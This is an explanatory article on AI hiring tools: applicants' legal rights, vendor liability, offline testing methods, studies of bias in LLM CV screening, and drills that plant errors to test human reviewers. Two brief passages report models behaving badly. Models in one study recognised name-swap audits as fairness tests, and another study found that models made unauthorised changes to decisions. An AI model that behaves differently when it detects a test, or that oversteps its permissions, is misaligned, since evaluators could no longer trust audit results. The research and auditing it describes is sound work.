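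For the engineer, such an explanation might be "you would have passed the cutoff if your application had listed SQL". He would immediately see that something had gone wrong, because his CV did list it. "What if?" explanations like this one confused some of the HR managers in Kalff and Simbeck's experiment. Applicants may find them easier to understand, because one sentence about their own application is simpler than the experiment's dashboard, which ranked several people.

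Article 86 of the AI Act applies even when a person makes the final decision based on a high-risk system's output. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The postponement doesn't include this article, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify hiring systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so an applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 yet.

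The Colorado General Assembly requires an employer to describe an adverse decision and the system's role in plain language, and to explain the applicant's rights, within 30 days after the decision. On request, the employer must also name the system, its version and its developer, and give the types, categories and sources of the personal data it used. According to Staney, the adopted rules allow 15 days for this response.

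A version number is useful to an auditor, but most applicants first need to know why they were rejected. Colorado's law doesn't expressly require the employer to name the missing qualification. The employer could truthfully tell the engineer in a letter that a match score contributed to his rejection, without mentioning SQL. California's access right goes further in one respect. Zweifel-Keegan reports that it covers the specific output and the parameters that produced it. A score of 42 alone wouldn't help the engineer much either, though.

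### What an applicant can have corrected

The engineer's best argument under Colorado's law is that the missing SQL line makes his record inaccurate. The law lets him have incorrect personal data corrected, but it doesn't require an employer to correct opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations. It also doesn't expressly require the employer to recalculate a score based on incorrect data.

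Excluding scores makes some sense, because an applicant can rarely prove a prediction wrong. The Court of Justice made a similar distinction in its 2017 Nowak ruling on a failed accountancy exam. It held that the exam answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, but candidates couldn't use the right to correction to change wrong answers afterwards. A score calculated from a garbled CV is different, because the employer can show that the input was false and rerun the application.

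The engineer can instead ask for a human review, which Colorado employers must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". As Staney describes the rules, the employer has to confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without help from AI. If the employer sends its explanation 30 days after the rejection and he requests a review that day, the review could end on day 75, almost 11 weeks after the rejection. If the employer fills the post in six weeks, the engineer may win his appeal after the job is gone.

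The Platform Work Directive sets much shorter deadlines, probably because losing an account stops a worker's income at once. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension or termination no later than the day it takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must reverse it or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. Even if only one worker complained, it must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, including changing the system or no longer using it where appropriate.

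The AI Act makes the vendor mainly responsible for correcting a high-risk system. The vendor must fix, withdraw or disable a system that doesn't meet the Act's requirements, and inform the employers that use it. An employer that has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and tell the vendor and the authorities. It isn't clear that a parser dropping a line from some CVs would be serious enough to require the employer to do this.

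The GDPR's accuracy principle may be the most useful rule for people who never complained. Employers must take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate personal data without delay, whether or not anyone asks. They must also pass corrections on to other recipients of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An employer that discovers 60 garbled CVs must therefore correct those records if it still holds them, but the principle doesn't clearly require it to reconsider the rejections.

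### Who answers for the vendor's software

Discrimination law still applies to employers when they use a vendor's software to make decisions. It is harder to say whether the vendor is liable too. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

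In July 2024 the court in *Mobley v. Workday* allowed the plaintiff, a job applicant, to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. It reasoned that, as he described the software, employers had delegated to the software their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates. It dismissed his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he hadn't alleged that Workday found jobs for people. In May 2025 the court let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

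If the agency argument succeeds, vendors will have a strong reason to test their products and keep records, because they could owe damages to their customers' job applicants. The Eightfold plaintiffs are trying to hold a vendor liable under credit-reporting law instead. In either case, employers are unlikely to be able to shift their own liability to vendors, because an agent's liability normally adds to that of the company it acts for.

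The Colorado General Assembly requires courts in discrimination cases to divide fault between the vendor and the employer according to their share in the violation. A vendor is liable only if the employer used the product as intended, documented, marketed or contracted. Contracts generally can't make one company pay the damages for the other's discrimination. If an employer lowers its cutoff or adds a needless degree requirement, both companies will therefore want a record of what the vendor recommended.

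### The dispute over Colorado's rules

Much of the argument in Colorado concerns cost. Crenshaw asked the attorney general to delay the duties until at least 12 months after the final rules, or to phase them in, starting with those that matter most, such as human review. He complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. The attorney general's office had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which doesn't bind it later. His complaint is fair when rules are adopted six weeks before the law takes effect.

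Crenshaw's objections to the scope are more mixed. The October draft required employers to name each source of personal data, including courts, schools and data brokers, and presumed that they knew where their vendors' data came from. Crenshaw wanted them to disclose only categories, such as "public records". An employer may be unable to trace every supplier behind a vendor, but an applicant who is told only that an error came from a public record can't correct it at its source.

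He also wanted to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, since these tools have no discretion. That would exempt some of the errors that are easiest to prove. For example, a rule that rejects everyone without a degree is easy to understand, but it may turn away hundreds of people who could do the job.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the state agree that human involvement should count but disagree on how to establish it. The Chamber's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* asked for objective indicators, such as authority to consider more information and to approve, change or reject a recommendation, though a reviewer could have all this authority and never use it. An August draft was more demanding about appeals, and according to the law firm Seyfarth, it required the reviewer, where feasible, to be independent of the person who made the original decision and not subordinate to them.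 Crenshaw thought the October version of the review rule still went beyond the statute.

Privacy and consumer groups, by contrast, called for stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing. The groups have reason for concern, because applicants can't sue under the statute or correct a score, and their right to a review depends on what is commercially reasonable.

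Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, the office must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing if it thinks a fix is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. For the 2026–27 budget year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. That employee will have little time to check whether recruiters open applicants' CVs, because the law also covers housing, lending, insurance, education and health care.

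## What offline tests of the system can show

An employer doesn't have to wait for a regulator to check its software. It can test the system before launch in four main ways.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases | Past applications that the developer didn't use for training, with known outcomes | Error rates, and how well scores match outcomes |
| Replay | All the applications for one past vacancy, with its requirements and cutoff | A shortlist to compare with the original one |
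| Changed CV | Two versions of a CV that differ in one feature | Whether the score or decision changes |
| Shadow running | Live applications, with the output hidden from recruiters | Decisions to compare with the recruiters', and technical faults |

### Past vacancies and live applications

For a held-out test, the developer sets some past cases aside before training the model, then has the model score them. The most recent cases are better than a random selection, because the system will have to score next year's applicants using what it learned from earlier ones. Nobody outside the company that built a general-purpose language model knows which public CVs were in its training data, which is partly why Castleman and colleagues wrote new ones.

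Held-out cases can show whether scores are calibrated. Suppose 40 past applicants scored in the 60s and 22 of them passed an interview. The employer can tell recruiters that a score in the 60s has meant about a 55% chance of passing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 70%. If 50% of the applicants who scored in the 50s passed, a ten-point difference in scores means little. The employer should choose its cutoff on one set of cases and check it on another, because if it tries 50 cutoffs, the best one will have done well partly by luck.

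A replay tests more of the process. The employer loads the original CV files for a past vacancy and lets the parser, model and cutoff produce a shortlist. Someone then reads the files on which the system and the recruiters disagreed. The vacancy should be one that recruiters handled without AI. We can run software on old cases but can't do the same with people, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, so nobody can find out how a recruiter who saw a score would have decided without it.

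In a shadow run, the software processes every live application and stores its output where recruiters can't see it, while they decide as usual. An employer might discover that the parser fails on CVs photographed with a phone, a problem that earlier tests would have missed if the archive had no such CVs. If recruiters could see the scores, they would probably agree with them more often, and the system would look better than it is. The employer also needs to decide beforehand what to do if the system finds a strong applicant whom the recruiters missed. Telling the recruiters helps the applicant, but their decision on that application is then no longer independent of the system's output.

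### Nobody knows how the rejected would have done

An employer learns how well people do a job only if it hires them. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. D'Amour encountered it as a graduate student while helping a small-loans company test a model. Repayment records showed whether the model was right to reject loans that an officer had approved, but there were no such records for checking its approval of loans that the officer had refused.

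Suppose an employer hired 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of the 100 did the job well. The employer then runs the same applications through a new system, which would also have hired 100 people.

| Applicants | Number | Did the job well |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hired, and the system would hire them too | 70 | 48 |
| Hired, but the system would reject them | 30 | 12 |
| Rejected, but the system would hire them | 30 | Unknown |
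| Rejected, and the system would reject them too | 870 | Unknown |

Counting only the people with known results, the system was right about 48 of 70, or 69%, compared with 60% for the employer. But this comparison assumes that the 30 rejected applicants would have done as well as the 70. The system would have made 48 good hires if none of the 30 had done well, and 78 if all of them had. It would have made more good hires than the employer's 60 only if more than 12 of the 30 had done well.

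The worst and best cases are bounds on the true answer. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing the cost of errors under two ways of deciding. Without other information about the applicants, the distance between the bounds is:

(1 + ℓ) × P(people reject and the system accepts)

ℓ is how bad it is to wrongly reject a good applicant, relative to wrongly accepting a bad one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the distance is 2 × 30/1,000, or 60 decisions in 1,000. In the example, the system would make between 36 fewer and 24 more mistakes than the employer did. The 870 people whom both rejected affect recall but not this comparison.

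Selective labels can also distort what a model learns. An employer that knows its past hiring was biased can't assume which way the model will err, because that depends on how the employer discriminated. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) imagines a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and, among female applicants, hires only those with below-average interviews. A model trained on his hires will underestimate women. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a manager who sets a higher bar for African Americans. The African Americans he hires are unusually good, so the model may overestimate other African American applicants.

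### Partial remedies

The cheapest remedy is to have experts rate the 30 applications with unknown outcomes without seeing the score or the original decision. Their ratings show whether the applicants look qualified, but not how well they would have done the job. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a way of combining expert judgements with observed outcomes, in simulations where outcomes were missing for cases that people had screened out. The combined method did best in every case except the one where the experts all made the same mistake.

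An employer can get better evidence by admitting some rejected applicants at random and seeing how they do, although this is no longer an offline test. Interviewing these applicants costs less than hiring them. In the earlier example, interviewing 30 rejected applicants chosen at random would find about two qualified people. The employer would learn more about a new system by choosing at random only from the rejected applicants whom that system would accept.

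*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers, where an algorithm overrode experienced screeners' choices of whom to interview in randomly selected cases. Candidates whom only the algorithm had picked were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than those whom both had picked. The interviewers didn't know who had picked each candidate. Replaying the algorithm on past records couldn't have shown this, because the company would not have interviewed the candidates whom only the algorithm picked. But the algorithm chose whom to admit to the interviews, so we learn little about the applicants whom both it and the screeners rejected.

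*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) scored a Fortune 500 company's past applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, rather than running an experiment. Among applicants the company had interviewed, those with high model scores were much more likely to be hired. The researchers estimated results for the other applicants from those of interviewed applicants with similar CVs. This works only if the screeners hadn't relied on information missing from the CV data when choosing whom to interview.

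They could partly check that assumption, because the company had assigned applicants to screeners at random. Applicants who got past a strict screener did no better afterwards than those who got past a lenient one. If screeners had been spotting hidden quality, the strict screeners' picks should have done better.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Estimated share later hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
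|---|---:|---:|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model that favours applicants it is less certain about | 27% | 24.3% |

An employer that tested only the quality of the shortlist would see little difference between the two models. Quality here means that the company offered the applicant a job and the applicant accepted. Li, Raymond and Bergman had job performance ratings for only a small share of the people hired, so most of their evidence depends on the judgement of the company's interviewers.

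### Using past decisions as the answer key

Many tests depend on human judgement even more directly, by counting the system as right whenever it agrees with what recruiters decided. Suppose recruiters were right in 80% of past cases. A system that copied them perfectly would score 100% on the test and be right 80% of the time. A better system, right 90% of the time, would agree with them in only about 74% of cases if its mistakes were independent of theirs:

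0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

An employer that bought the system with the higher test score would get the worse one.

Before an employer tests the system against its past hiring decisions, it needs to know whether those decisions were good. Campion argues that researchers should presume past hiring data to be unbiased until someone shows otherwise, because groups may really differ in skills or credentials. He is right that a difference between groups doesn't by itself prove bias, but the employer still needs to check the decisions. It could have two people reassess 100 old files, half of them rejections, without seeing names or the original decisions. If they disagree with a third of those decisions, the employer shouldn't judge the system by whether it matches them.

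### Changing one feature of a CV

In a changed-CV test, removing a required skill should lower an applicant's score, while changing the applicant's name should leave it alone.

The size of the difference between two CVs affects how often a model picks the stronger one. When the CVs differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger one in 99% of Castleman and colleagues' pairs. When they differed by one, it did so in 87% or 93%, depending on which model had written the CVs. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 86–97% to 50–59%. Most models erred mainly by refusing to choose. This does little harm if undecided cases go to a person, but a lot if the software treats them as rejections. Accuracy was about nine percentage points lower on average with real CVs from Reddit, so tests with constructed CVs probably overstate the models' accuracy.

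A CV's presentation can change how a model compares candidates, though it shouldn't. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each CV in five ways. One version had smoother, AI-style prose, and another imitated the damage that text extraction can do to a layout. They had small open models score each CV separately, then compared candidates' scores. Llama-3.1-8B, the model best at recognising stronger candidates, gave a different result for 29.6% of pairs of candidates when only the presentation changed, and Mistral-7B did so for 41.4%.

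These figures include changes from a tie to a one-point lead, so not every change is a reversal. Larger models may also be more consistent. Still, an employer can easily repeat the test by saving 50 of its own CVs in a second layout and running both versions through the system.

Tests that vary only the applicant's name need repeating whenever the model changes. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or White. With GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, only the White-sounding applicant advanced in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black-sounding names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear gap. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names.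 The study included only one model from 2023, so we can't tell how typical it was. Still, an employer that relied on an old test after an update could have been wrong about which group was at a disadvantage.

The result of a name test can depend as much on the test's design as on the names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Candidates listed first gained about 0.11 places in a ranking of four, an effect comparable to or larger than any demographic effect on that measure.

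When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for the names, the models always tied them and, when asked what the request was for, usually recognised a fairness test. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. An employer can learn little from those ties about ordinary use, where applications differ in quality. When the researchers hid the names among applications of varying quality, the models volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time. The researchers also checked their method by planting artificial disparities in triage rankings, and it reliably found the larger ones but not the smallest. An employer could run the same check before trusting a result of "no bias found".

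Changing only one thing at a time also makes it easier to tell what caused a difference in results. The software in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) does this when it generates test CVs. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. But the versions also differed in wording, with men more often described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic".

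Keita and colleagues then separated the effect of a CV's wording from that of its name, title and pronouns, using 300 CVs, four models and two instructions. The wording raised the male estimate in all eight combinations of model and instruction, while the name, title and pronouns detectably raised it in four. Removing names would therefore have fixed only part of the problem. The results also depend on which output is tested, because the models' job recommendations differed only slightly in how often they suggested management roles.

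### Four models and six kinds of answer

Roy and colleagues' November 2026 study is the most detailed test of how the form of the answer affects screening. For each of 14 jobs in India, GPT-5.6 wrote a CV that met all the requirements but had none of the preferred qualifications. The researchers made 14 more versions of each CV by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, for a total of 210 CVs. Fifteen experts, who could see the edits highlighted, agreed with the intended order in about 80% of their judgements, so that order is a good answer key, though open to dispute.

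The researchers used four language models to assess the CVs in six formats: shortlist or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two CVs, and a ranking of four CVs. They repeated each assessment 20 times. The table shows the share of the 14 jobs for which a model shortlisted the CV less often, or gave it a lower average score, after required qualifications were removed from it.

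| Model | Shortlisted less often: one removed | Three removed | Lower score: one removed | Three removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 36% | 86% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 86% | 79% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 14% | 79% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Scores showed differences that pass/fail answers did not. For the backend software engineer, MiniMax's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 when three required skills were missing, yet it shortlisted both versions every time. The comparison somewhat favors scores, though, because any drop in the average counts, however small. Random variation alone would lower the score in up to half of the jobs, while a pass/fail answer that never changes gets 0%.

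An employer also can't use a higher score sensitivity to decide where to set the cutoff. The cutoff that best reproduced each model's own pass/fail answers was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron, and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS.

A cutoff may fit a model's answers well and still be wrong. Nemotron's cutoff reproduced its pass/fail answers almost perfectly, with a balanced accuracy (which weights shortlistings and rejections equally) of 98.7%. But for most jobs, those answers stayed the same when three required qualifications were removed from the CV. If the qualifications were really mandatory, the model must have been wrong about at least one of the two versions. A cutoff fitted to its answers reproduces that mistake, so an employer should set the cutoff against good outcomes or careful human assessments instead.

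The results also show how much the software engineer's score could fall if a single line were lost. The researchers estimated that removing SQL alone lowered his score by about 4 points with DeepSeek or Nemotron, 8 with MiniMax and 20 with GPT-OSS. Removing automated testing, which the job also required, slightly raised his score with DeepSeek and Nemotron. A recruiter who saw only a single overall score would not see these effects.

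A checklist lets a recruiter compare each entry with the CV. All four models reliably noticed added qualifications, but they detected removed ones at rates from 26% (MiniMax) to 87% (DeepSeek). Recruiters using such a checklist should therefore check the CV for evidence of the qualifications marked as met, as well as those marked as unmet.

All four models picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, and the strongest of four most often when it came last. Vohra and Ravikiran found an advantage for the first position instead, so employers cannot apply one general correction. An employer can run each pair in both orders and send the pair to a person if the answers conflict. Four CVs already have 24 possible orders, so checking every order of a long list would take a very large number of runs.

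Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and other surnames, but scores for individual names could differ. When an engineering CV lacked two required qualifications, GPT-OSS scored it 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Both names scored 85 with the complete CV. In a separate test with names common among American ethnic groups, 29 comparisons showed significant differences for Nemotron and none did for the other three models. Averaging the results of all four models would have understated the differences in Nemotron's scores.

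In the study, explicit permission rules reduced unauthorised changes to decisions, and a model's stated reasons could be inconsistent with its decision. But the study did not cover CV parsing, use data on job performance or test recruiters. A model could pass every test in the study and still reject the engineer because the parser had dropped a line from the CV.

### Personality scores that changed with the file format

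A simple test can expose an unsuitable product. In an earlier audit, *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) examined Humantic AI and Crystal, which inferred applicants' personalities from CVs or LinkedIn profiles. The vendors treated the two sources as interchangeable, so the researchers submitted both for the same people. Each product's results differed substantially between the two sources. Crystal also often scored the same CV differently depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text.

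The researchers could find this fault without knowing anyone's true personality, because if a score changes with the file format, at least one of the scores is wrong. Stable scores can still be wrong, though. A system that gave everybody 50 would be perfectly stable but useless.

Rhea and colleagues cite a standard for tests used to make decisions about individuals, which asks for a reliability of at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95. Reliability is a correlation between repeated measurements. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.90, the typical error in one score is:

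10 × √(1 − 0.90) ≈ 3.2 points

The error in the difference between two applicants' scores is √2 times the error in a single score, or about 4.5 points. A gap of less than about nine points could easily be noise, even though the test meets the minimum standard.

Campion reports that machine-learning personality scores can correlate with people's answers to personality questionnaires, but that nobody has yet shown that these scores predict job performance, which remains the main gap in the research. Researchers have also begun to test the stability of language models. Chen and Xiao tested how one older model responded to different kinds of change and found that damaged layouts altered the most comparisons (47%), followed by AI-polished prose (40%).

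### When a test goes out of date

Changes in how applicants write are also a reason to repeat tests, even if the software hasn't changed. Applicants now use language models to write CVs and answer interview questions, and Campion warns that this may make such material less useful for predicting performance. A phrase that once distinguished careful writers may now be common, so a held-out test on CVs from 2022 can't show how well the system assesses current applications.

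Jobs also change. If a customer service team moves from telephone calls to written chat, last year's performance ratings partly reflect a skill the job no longer needs. The old model may still predict those ratings accurately, so the employer has to notice that they are the wrong thing to predict. A manager who knows the work is more likely to notice this than the vendor.

The employer can rerun its stored test cases after each such change. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that a result for one format doesn't carry over to another, so the employer should test the version recruiters will use. It should also withhold some cases from the vendor, because if the vendor adjusts the prompt until all the stored cases come out right, the employer will no longer know how the system handles unfamiliar ones.

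### What to tell the reviewers

The results can answer several of the questions that HR staff need to understand. Instead of telling reviewers that the system "may make mistakes", the employer could give them a page of findings, such as:

- Of past interviewees who scored in the 60s, 55% passed.
- The checklist often marks a missing qualification as present.
- Two-column CVs lose lines, so open the original file.
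- We tested version 4 in October, on applicants for engineering jobs only.

The page should also list what the employer couldn't measure, especially how rejected applicants would have done. Otherwise a reviewer may mistake the success rate among interviewed applicants for the success rate among all applicants.

Offline tests can't show whether the HR officer will read the page, remember it on her eightieth CV of the day, or feel able to overrule a score of 42. A replay leaves her out. Shadow running includes her decisions but hides the score from her, so the employer doesn't learn how she will decide when she can see it.

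## Testing reviewers, records and corrections before launch

An employer can test how an HR officer decides when she can see the system's score by giving her copied or made-up applications on her usual screen, some with deliberately wrong scores. Her decisions in the test affect nobody. The employer can then use the same applications to check whether an outsider can reconstruct her decisions and how long it takes to correct the wrong ones.

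### Where such tests already exist

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, so their employers use software that inserts pre-recorded images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022). Many countries require this software, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. Britain's breast-screening programme similarly gives its staff sets of mammograms whose diagnoses are already known.

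The US Food and Drug Administration recommends that makers of medical devices watch at least 15 people from each group of intended users carry out critical tasks with the finished product. Fifteen users are enough to discover common problems. If a confusing button causes one user in five to make a mistake, the chance that at least one of 15 users will make it is 1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%. But 15 users are too few to measure an error rate precisely.

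Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that government agencies should have to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. He wants developers to run quick experiments with laypeople, then test the most promising arrangements on practitioners. An agency would adopt the algorithm only if these experiments suggested that it improved decisions and that staff could oversee it, and if the agency had a plan for monitoring after adoption. Green was writing about governments, but an employer that presents its recruiters as a safeguard is also claiming that human oversight works.

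Data protection regulators already recommend parts of such a test. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, advises organisations to test an algorithm with the people who will review its output, and to find out how much time they need and what they don't know. It also suggests "mystery shopping", which means deliberately introducing misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers object. The ICO's *Human review* lists mystery shopping as an option and asks for a written test plan with a sample size, a target accuracy and an acceptable tolerance. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommends regularly planting anomalies and measuring how accurately and quickly staff respond.

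None of these documents specifies how many errors to plant in a hiring test or what score is good enough. They also don't describe a rehearsal in which an outsider reconstructs decisions or an employer corrects a planted fault. The drills, pass marks and numbers of cases below are therefore suggestions, and nobody has yet shown that they predict how an employer's staff will perform.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

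Suppose five reviewers will use the system. Each gets 120 applications, 100 with the right output and 20 with a wrong one. At three minutes per application, each reviewer needs six hours. The 20 errors should come from every source of wrong decisions, and most should be false rejections, because reviewers are least likely to look for those.

| Source | Example of a planted error | False rejections | Undeserved passes |
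|---|---|---:|---:|
| Data | The parser has dropped the line about SQL | 5 | 1 |
| Rule | The system demands a degree that the job description doesn't mention | 3 | 1 |
| Model | The fields are right, but the score ignores relevant experience | 4 | 2 |
| Earlier reviewer | A colleague's note says "no testing experience", and the CV shows two years of it | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 14 | 6 |

To establish the right answers, two people who know the job can read each file without seeing the score, and the tester can then drop any files they disagree on. This may remove quite a few, since even Roy and colleagues' experts didn't always agree with the intended order. Old CVs make the most realistic cases, provided the tester changes the names and employers and is allowed to reuse the data.

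The applications should appear in the real dashboard, in their usual order, with no instruction to open every file. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager who was trained to review all the scores, but in practice looks at the "green" candidates first and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. A test that showed her one file at a time would make her read applications she normally skips, and so would greatly overstate how well she reviews. An error in a file she never opened counts as missed. Law and colleagues also found that people paid less attention to measures an extra click away, so the test should use the same screens as the real work.

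For each file, the tester records whether the reviewer opened it, what she decided, why, and how long she took. For each override, the tester should also check that the applicant appears on the interview list.

This last check matters because a reviewer may have the right to override a system but be unable to exercise it. EDPS (2025) describes an algorithm that Poland's employment service used from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much help jobseekers would get. Advisers could formally change its classifications, but they had too much work and too little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A test of the advisers alone might have shown that they could spot mistakes, but not that some managers kept them from correcting those mistakes. Any manager who normally approves overrides needs to take part too.

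In the test, reviewers also have to work at the speed they will work at after launch. If the employer expects 1,000 applications and has set aside 25 hours for reviewing them, each gets 90 seconds, so a test at three minutes per file is a poor guide to how many errors reviewers will catch. Testing both speeds shows how much another 25 hours of review would help. For example, reviewers might find 9 of 20 errors at 90 seconds per file and 15 at three minutes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about people who review the work of AI systems in software testing, similarly compares the median review time with the time available. It also recommends measuring how many planted faults reviewers find without help.

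To tell whether the system improves its recruiters' decisions, an employer needs them to review some applications without the score. The tester can split the applications into two batches of similar difficulty and randomly choose which batch each reviewer sees with scores. If recruiters get 88% of decisions right alone and 87% with the system, the employer may still want the system because it saves time, but can't say that it has made hiring more accurate.

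Suppose one reviewer finds 14 of the 20 errors and wrongly changes 10 of the 100 right outputs. She leaves 6 + 10 = 16 wrong decisions, four fewer than the system would have made alone. If she had changed 25 right outputs, she would have left 31.

### What 14 out of 20 means

Finding 14 of 20 errors is a catch rate of 70%, but she might have done better or worse with a different 20. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If p is the observed rate, n the number of errors and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

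[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If she catches 14 of 20 errors, this gives a range of about 48% to 85%, so she may miss anywhere from about half of all errors like these to about one in seven. If she catches 70 of 100, the range is about 60% to 78%.

The five reviewers together see 5 × 20 = 100 errors, so it is tempting to use the narrower range for the group. But the formula assumes that the answers are independent, and answers from the same person aren't. A reviewer who never opens the original CV will miss one parsing error after another. Suppose the five find 19, 17, 14, 12 and 8 errors, or 70 in total. A common correction divides the number of answers by:

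1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per person, and ρ measures how much more alike one person's answers are than answers from different people. In this example ρ is about 0.17, so the 100 answers are worth only 100 / (1 + 19 × 0.17) ≈ 24 independent ones. The range for reviewers in general is then roughly 50% to 85%, hardly narrower than for a single reviewer tested on 20 errors. With only five people, even that range is optimistic. To learn about future recruiters, the employer should test more people instead of giving the same five more files.

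If these five people will do all the reviewing, their individual scores matter more than an average meant to represent other possible reviewers. The range for the person who found 19 errors is 76% to 99%, and the range for the person who found eight is 22% to 61%. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be luck, and the employer can ask what the better reviewer does differently.

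If all five reviewers see the same 20 errors, one extremely subtle error can also produce five misses. Giving each reviewer a different set avoids this but takes more work to prepare. A reasonable compromise is to use several sets and have more than one person review each.

### Finding out why they missed an error

The employer can't tell from the score what to repair. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for noticing a problem and two for acting on it. The table applies these conditions to errors from the test.

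| Condition | How it might fail in hiring | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The information is available | The screen shows the parsed fields but not the CV | Show both |
| The reviewer notices it | She had the CV open but didn't see the SQL line | Highlight text that the parser didn't use |
| She interprets it correctly | She saw "PostgreSQL" and didn't know that it involves SQL | Teach her, or ask someone who does the job |
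| She is able to act | She believed that only her manager could advance a low scorer | Give her the authority in writing |
| Acting is practical | An override takes four screens and ten minutes | Simplify the form |

Only one of these five repairs is mainly training. The tester can work out which repair applies by looking at the log and then going through the missed cases with the reviewer, preferably on the same day, while she still remembers what she was thinking.

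Gaube and colleagues tried out their template on four fields, including hiring. When they wrote down who did what in the hiring case, they found that two people had formal responsibility for oversight and each might leave it to the other. An employer can test whether this happens. If two reviewers work independently and each misses 30% of errors, both will miss about 9%, provided they don't tend to miss the same ones. If the second reviewer approves files after seeing that the first has approved them, the employer is paying for a second review that catches few additional errors.

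### Reconstructing decisions from the records

The test has now produced hundreds of decisions. The tester can use them to check the records, because the cause of every planted error is known. Someone who took no part in the test gets 20 decisions, including ten with planted errors, and has to say what the applicant sent, what the system did with it, which version and cutoff applied, what the reviewer saw, and why the application succeeded or failed. They may use the stored records but may not ask anyone what happened.

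The test should count a reviewer's "I can't tell" separately from a wrong answer. A wrong answer, such as blaming the engineer when the parser lost his SQL line, is worse because in a real complaint it would lead the employer to confidently confirm its own mistake.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for gaps that exist because nobody thought to record something. A checklist written by the people who designed the records will probably have the same gaps. An outsider trying to answer a particular question notices them quickly. For example, the records may contain the reviewer's decision but not the order in which the dashboard listed the applicants, so nobody can tell whether she scrolled down to the engineer.

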